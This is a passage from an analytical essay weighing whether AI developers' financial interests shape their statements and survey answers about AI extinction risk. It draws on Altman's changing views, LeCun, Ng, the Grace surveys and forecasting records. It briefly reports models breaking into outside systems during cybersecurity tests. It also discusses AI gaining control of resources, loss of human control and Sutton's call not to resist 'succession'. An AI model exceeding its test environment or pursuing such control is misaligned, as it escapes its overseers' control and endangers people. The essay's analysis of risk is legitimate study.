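These studies make it more plausible that AI companies' interests affect what their researchers conclude. But most of what experts say about human extinction is argument and forecast, because nobody can measure it in a trial the way researchers measure a drug's effects on patients. The closest medical equivalent to a claim about AI risk is a finding about a drug's harms, and the Cochrane evidence on bias in those findings is very weak. The ratio of 1.37 came from only four papers, and its confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is compatible with a large bias or none.

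It would also be difficult to repeat the comparison for AI, because AI researchers seldom declare their interests. In *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, Hagendorff and Meding (2020) searched 10,772 papers from three leading conferences. Between 15% and 20% of the purely academic papers acknowledged a company, but only three of all the papers included an explicit statement about conflicts of interest. Industry papers did not lag behind academic ones in considering social impact, but they measured this by searching for certain terms, which does not show whether a paper judged the dangers fairly.

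### Sam Altman, 2015 to 2026

Altman has talked about extinction for long enough that we can compare his statements with his changing interests. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to appear but unlikely to kill everyone. In an interview that June, he predicted that AI would probably end the world, but that some great companies would appear first. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, reports that he also said in the interview that he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research if he were president, which suggests his prediction was less flippant than it sounds.

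In May 2023 Altman signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as did Hassabis, Hinton and more than 350 others, according to Goudarzi (2023). By November Altman was saying that he didn't think we were all going to go extinct and that "it's going to be great". In September 2024 he published an essay in which the only downside he specified was disruption to jobs. When Fox News asked him around that time about AI taking over, he said that society was already much smarter than any individual, and that people knew how to deal with such things as long as power was spread fairly evenly.

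His tone then changed again. In April, he warned in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) that a good outcome was not guaranteed, and framed the danger as a question of who would hold power. In September, he named two ways that AI could go very badly, the first being that humans lose control of it (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). On 30 November, he called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people.

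One explanation is that Altman says whatever suits OpenAI. A reader commenting on Lovely's article suggested that Altman had used fear of extinction to attract funding, then played it down once neglecting safety became more profitable. Lovely guesses that Altman believed what he wrote in 2015 and later came under pressure from investors, lawyers and especially the prospect of regulation. Some of Altman's recent statements also look convenient for OpenAI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that he offers a choice between a few companies controlling superintelligence and everybody having access, and leaves out a market with many competing providers. Strategy would explain why he signed the extinction statement in the same year that he left extinction out of the concerns he described to Congress. But it could explain almost any sequence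 of statements, which makes it hard to test.

If motivated reasoning were the main cause, we would expect Altman to have sincerely become calmer as his stake in OpenAI's success grew. His statements up to 2024 fit that explanation, but in 2026 he became more alarmed, although the company had even more to lose. Motivated reasoning can account for that only if the evidence had become too strong to explain away.

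Altman may instead have responded honestly to events. ChatGPT mostly did what people asked, which could have reassured him. Lovely thinks it would be a grave mistake to conclude from this that we could control a superintelligence. But the reason Altman gave Fox News was at least as true in 2015, so it can't explain why he changed his mind. New evidence better explains his later alarm. By the end of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*.

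Altman probably sounded calmer in 2023 and 2024 mainly because of his position at OpenAI, and he probably sounded alarmed again later more because of events than because of that position. His public statements can't show whether he became calmer or just chose to sound that way.

### The people who reassure

People who accuse others of profiting from alarm about AI have commercial interests too. In July 2026 Huang gathered support for a letter in favour of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If more companies ran their own models, Nvidia would probably have more customers for its chips. Four days later, Mark Zuckerberg argued that giving everyone "personal superintelligence" would protect people from a future controlled by a handful of companies and governments. LeCun worked for Zuckerberg for over a decade and has since founded his own AI company. Ng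 runs a fund that starts AI companies and a business that teaches people to use AI. Strict licensing of AI could hurt all four men commercially.

In 2014, Zuckerberg tried to quieten Musk's warnings about AI, bringing along several Facebook researchers, including LeCun. This is the best evidence that interests affected what an AI developer said, because Zuckerberg was reportedly worried about what lawmakers would think. That is a concern about regulation and has no bearing on whether Musk was wrong.

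LeCun also argues on technical grounds that evolution gave humans the desire to control resources and influence others, and that engineers have no reason to build such drives into AI. He says engineers would have to be extremely talented, yet too careless to add obvious safeguards, to produce a robot that destroyed everything in its path to fetch a coffee. Yampolskiy replies that such drives can arise without anyone building them in, because control over resources helps with almost any goal. The break-ins of 2026 lend this reply some support, because the models did not need a human-like lust for power to go beyond their test environments, and their talented engineers had failed to prevent it. But breaking into a system during a hacking test is far less serious than taking over the world, so LeCun could still be right that engineers will fix such faults in time.

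Ng's newsletter *Existential risk I don't get it* compares fear of AI to past panics, such as the beliefs that elevators caused brain fever and that recorded sound harmed babies. Those panics are a reason to be careful about new fears in general, but a weaker reason to dismiss this one, which Ng acknowledges prominent scientists now share.

### Other reasons for doubt

The optimism charge doesn't easily explain why so many developers warn about AI's dangers. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed the 2023 extinction statement, while Nadella, his chief executive, dismissed such concerns, though both had a large stake in the company. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun built their reputations on the same technology and also disagree about its dangers.

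In *Facing AI extinction*, published in New Scientist in April 2023, the AI researcher David Krueger attributes researchers' doubts to the field's history instead. He writes that by 2012, after several waves of hype had come to nothing, most researchers were working on narrow tasks such as driving and had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. When outsiders began to worry about extinction, researchers dismissed them as ignorant. Krueger had once assumed that the researchers had good reasons for not worrying, but in his experience they often didn't know the arguments themselves. He now runs a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, so he has a stake in the question too.

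The timing supports him. In 2009 a panel of experts convened by the field's main scientific association already doubted that humans would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The fortunes since made from AI cannot explain that view, although the panellists did have careers and a discipline to protect.

Bengio read the arguments in 2019 and carried on as before. He changed his mind when he saw a machine do things he had thought were decades away. This fits Krueger's point about past disappointments better than his point about ignorance, because if ignorance were the whole explanation, reading the arguments should have been enough to worry Bengio.

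### Admitting the danger and building anyway

A narrower version of the charge applies to developers who accept that AI is dangerous. They may estimate the risk accurately while their interests bias what they decide to do about it.

Some people might build dangerous AI without deceiving themselves about the risk. Krueger thinks that many would deploy a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful, even if it had a 1% chance of killing everyone. Others are less troubled by the outcome. Google's cofounder Larry Page has reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist", and the AI pioneer Richard Sutton has said that AI could displace us and that "we should not resist succession", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). Sinclair's remark doesn't apply to these people, since they appear to understand the danger. Their critics disagree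 with them about what is worth protecting and who may take risks with other people's lives.

Some developers who do want humanity to survive are better described as rationalising. They often say that if they stopped, someone less careful would build the technology. That could be true of one company, but the leading companies can't all be the most careful, and each has a motive to think it is. Ethics Unwrapped adds that developers can easily picture losing their jobs or falling behind a competitor, whereas a takeover by a kind of machine that doesn't exist yet is hard to imagine.

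OpenAI called for limits on superintelligence and said in the same announcement that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The two positions are compatible if the next few models will be safe enough and the limits arrive in time. But someone who badly wanted to continue would want to believe both assumptions. A company could reduce the suspicion of bias by naming in advance the test results that would make it stop, and letting outsiders judge whether they had occurred.

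## Do surveys and forecasting records show that views follow interests?

The two charges imply opposite survey results. If developers underrate danger to protect their income and self-respect, industry researchers should give lower estimates of the risk than academics do. If companies profit from alarm and their staff have come to believe the warnings, industry researchers should give higher estimates. Anonymous surveys are a fairer test of this than public statements, because respondents gain nothing by saying what investors or regulators want to hear. But anonymity doesn't remove motivated reasoning, since people who have talked themselves into a view will report it sincerely.

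### Industry and academic researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison. The survey was sent in October 2023 to everyone the researchers could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 people answered. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median was 5% in both industry and academia.

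Respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, on the assumption that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median industry researcher gave 12.75% to an extremely good outcome and 30% to one that was good on balance, compared with 10% and 25% among academics. The medians for neutral, bad and extremely bad outcomes were the same in both groups. Industry researchers were therefore slightly more hopeful about the benefits but thought a catastrophe just as likely, which gives very little support to the charge of developer optimism and none to the charge of profitable alarm.

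People tend to give round numbers, so if many researchers in both groups answer 5%, the medians may hide a modest difference in outlook. But on the same question, respondents who had graduated in Asia gave a median of 10%, while those who had graduated in North America and Europe gave 5%. The median therefore varied more with where people had studied than with whether a company employed them.

Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that thinking about the danger may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more. Either way, the result does not fit easily with the view, held by 55% of researchers in the same survey, that people's concerns about future risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

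Seniority is another rough test, since someone who has spent decades on AI has more self-respect invested in it than a newcomer. Among all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 48% of those with 20 or more years in their field. The gap fits the optimism charge, but it may also reflect that older researchers lived through more of the failed hype that Krueger blames for the field's complacency. Researchers with over 10,000 citations, who presumably have the most reputation to protect, were close to the average at 56%.

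The next round, in 2024, had 1,580 respondents. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar, compared with between 41% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording. 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, compared with 70% in 2023. Alexander uses the 2024 results to argue that independent experts are as worried as company staff. Most respondents were academics, so the results do show that academics worry, but the figures he quotes do not separate them from company staff. The 2023 medians are better evidence for his claim.

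### Surveys that asked something else

Other surveys seem to contradict these results because they asked a different question. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers to name the one thing that worried them most, and only 3% named existential risk. Karanam, a member of the team, wrote an article titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered, "Our survey suggests not".

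But a researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still be more worried about something that is almost certain to happen. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents to the 2023 survey about 11 possible harms, the largest share, 86%, rated the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern. So the 3% figure measures how researchers rank their worries, and the 5% figure measures how likely they think one particular disaster is. A journalist can cite the 3% figure to show that experts are calm, or the 5% figure to show that they are frightened.

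The London team had expected AI researchers to think very differently from the public. The two groups did differ about AI's benefits, but their views of its risks were close. If working in AI made people overlook its dangers, we would expect a wider gap.

Opinions about slowing down may have changed since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked what rate of progress would make respondents most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose a slower rate and 39% a faster rate. The two questions are different, so the shift may be smaller than it looks. Support for a slowdown may not be testimony against interest, even from people who make their living from AI research.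 A professor who could never afford to train a frontier model would lose little if companies stopped training them, and might gain some influence.

Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts suggests an explanation for disagreement that has little to do with pay. The experts fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. The least worried experts also tended to know the least about the basic ideas of AI safety research. This fits Krueger's experience that colleagues who dismissed the danger often did not know the arguments. But interests could still contribute to this ignorance, because someone whose job depends on AI has a reason not to look for arguments against it.

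Researchers' views on how fast AI will improve do seem to vary with their employer. The newsletter The Attack Surface describes interviews with 25 researchers about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The researchers worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and at universities including Princeton, Berkeley and Stanford. Those at frontier companies were more inclined to expect explosive growth, while the academics were more sceptical. The Attack Surface acknowledges that companies "have every incentive to exaggerate", but argues that it is no longer safe to dismiss self-improvement as hype.

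### Who answers, and who asks

Some researchers distrust the surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scientific association, refused to take part in the survey by Grace and colleagues because he objected to how it framed the questions. The surveyors also have interests. Grace runs the survey for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both pay for work on reducing AI risk, funded the 2023 round. Only 15% of the people invited answered, so those who didn't might be much less worried.

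Grace replies to most of these complaints in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey. On framing, she says the survey asked half of the respondents about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before it mentioned extinction. It also asked about extinction in three ways, and each median answer was 5% or 10%.

These replies show that the result does not depend on one choice of words. They don't show that the numbers are accurate, because wording had enormous effects on other questions. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they gave the same chance of machines being able to do every *occupation* only by 2116, which makes little sense if an occupation is a bundle of tasks. In a separate study by the forecasting researcher Ezra Karger and colleagues, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk from AI nearly a million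 times lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. AI Impacts doubts that this explains the 5% median, since a researcher who means one in a million and wants to write a whole number would write 0 or 1. That seems right, but the effects of wording are too large to treat 5% as a measurement.

Grace says that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders. She adds that much of it, about $100,000, goes to paying respondents $50 each, which would make little sense if she wanted a biased sample. This is a good answer to the suspicion that she slants the survey for money, but a weaker one to the suspicion that people who already think the danger is important will choose questions that make it look important. The easy funding may also reflect what the funders believe.

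Non-response is the most serious of the three complaints. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction. About 10% of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Even if all of them gave high estimates and none belonged in the sample, removing them would move the median to roughly the 45th percentile of the existing answers, which AI Impacts says is still 5%. AI Impacts' best evidence against non-response bias is that respondents who had barely thought about the subject, and so are unlikely to have taken the survey to promote a cause, also gave a median of 5%.

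The shortage of industry researchers in the sample matters more for the comparison between employers. Grace and colleagues looked up samples of people who had and hadn't responded, and found that industry researchers were only 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents. If the industry researchers who answered were typical of their colleagues, this would hardly affect the comparison, because their median was the same as the academics'. But if the most complacent or most frightened developers were too busy to answer, the survey would have missed the people the charges are about.

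*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, points out that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. That bias comes from who becomes an AI researcher, so a higher response rate would not fix it.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the 2023 extinction question to people who had come to an event at Harvard University to hear about existential risk from AI. Before the event began, their median answer was in the range from 40% to 60% and their mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the AI researchers. Self-selection does not account for the whole difference, because the audience were not AI researchers, they chose from ranges instead of writing a number, the question had an extra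 phrase, and AI had advanced for more than two years in between. Even so, the roughly tenfold difference in medians suggests that self-selection by interest can have a large effect.

### Why employer is a poor measure of interest

The equal medians in the 2023 survey are weaker evidence against bias than they first appear, because "industry" and "academia" each mix people with strong and weak interests, which would shrink any real difference between the groups. "Industry" includes both an engineer with millions of dollars in OpenAI shares and a data scientist who predicts demand for a supermarket, and only the engineer stands to lose much from a ban on frontier models. "Academia" includes a professor who advises an AI company, another whose grant depends on AI being dangerous, and a third who studies the mathematics of small neural networks and has no particular stake. Hagendorff and Meding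 found that up to a fifth of purely academic papers acknowledged a company, which suggests that the groups also overlap a good deal.

Opposite effects could also cancel out. Some people join frontier companies because they fear AI and want to make it safer, which would raise the average risk estimate there. If they then became less worried as their shares grew in value, the company average could match the academic one even though interests had changed many people's views. When researchers find a difference, as in the interviews about self-improvement, job choice may explain it just as well as bias does.

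Unlike the bargaining experiments, a survey taken at one moment cannot separate these possibilities. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to ask doctoral students for their estimates before they looked for work, and again several years later. If those who joined frontier companies had become less worried than classmates who started with the same view, that would be much better evidence for the optimism charge than anything now available. However, the company employees would also have learned things about unreleased models that their classmates did not know, and that knowledge could explain the difference.

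### Whose forecasts have been right?

Another approach is to ask whether people with a stake in AI make worse predictions. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars, are a useful comparison because most of them have no career in AI to protect.

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked superforecasters and specialists how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. In the results that Grace and colleagues cite, the median superforecaster said 0.38% and the median AI specialist 3%, about eight times as much. Self-interest might lead AI specialists to inflate the danger of their own subject, but it wouldn't explain why experts on nuclear and biological risks gave 2%. Those experts gain nothing when people worry about AI, which if anything competes with their subjects for attention and grants. They may have a professional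 habit of taking catastrophes seriously, or they may have known something about them that the superforecasters didn't. The AI specialists' figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49% to 10%.

Nobody can score these forecasts before 2100, but forecasts of AI progress are easier to check. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were mostly the only group to overestimate it, and Todd thinks a good rule would have been to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

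| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who expected more than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average forecast) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
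| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a long-standing open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher in the 2024 survey) | Hundreds of important open problems solved by October 2026 |

The people with the least to gain from hype therefore made the largest errors. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI hype, called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". A listener who ignored Schmidt because of his ties to the industry would have had a worse forecast. Schmidt may have had a motive to exaggerate, but he was also in a good position to know, as people with such a motive often are.

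The record also counts against the claim that people who warn about AI exaggerate what it can do. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI advances very fast and may end in catastrophe, was among the most accurate forecasts that Todd reviewed. Events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed it described, but it underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion by September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

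These scores are limited evidence. Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so a finding that the sceptics were wrong suits him, although he also lists his own misses. The forecasts all cover the same 18 months, and when progress is unexpectedly fast, people who usually predict fast progress will score well. Company leaders can also help their own forecasts come true by spending more on what they predicted. Most forecasters, whatever their interests, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

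More importantly, Todd's scores test forecasts of progress and don't directly measure how well anyone predicts danger. An executive who correctly predicts that AI will soon prove famous theorems may still be wrong that his company will be able to control it. The scores do bear indirectly on the tournament, because a forecaster who expects AI to stay weak for decades has less reason to fear it this century. If the superforecasters of 2022 expected slow progress, as their colleagues did later, their estimate of 0.38% was probably too low by their own reasoning. How much too low depends on whether people can control very capable systems, and no group of forecasters has a track record on that.
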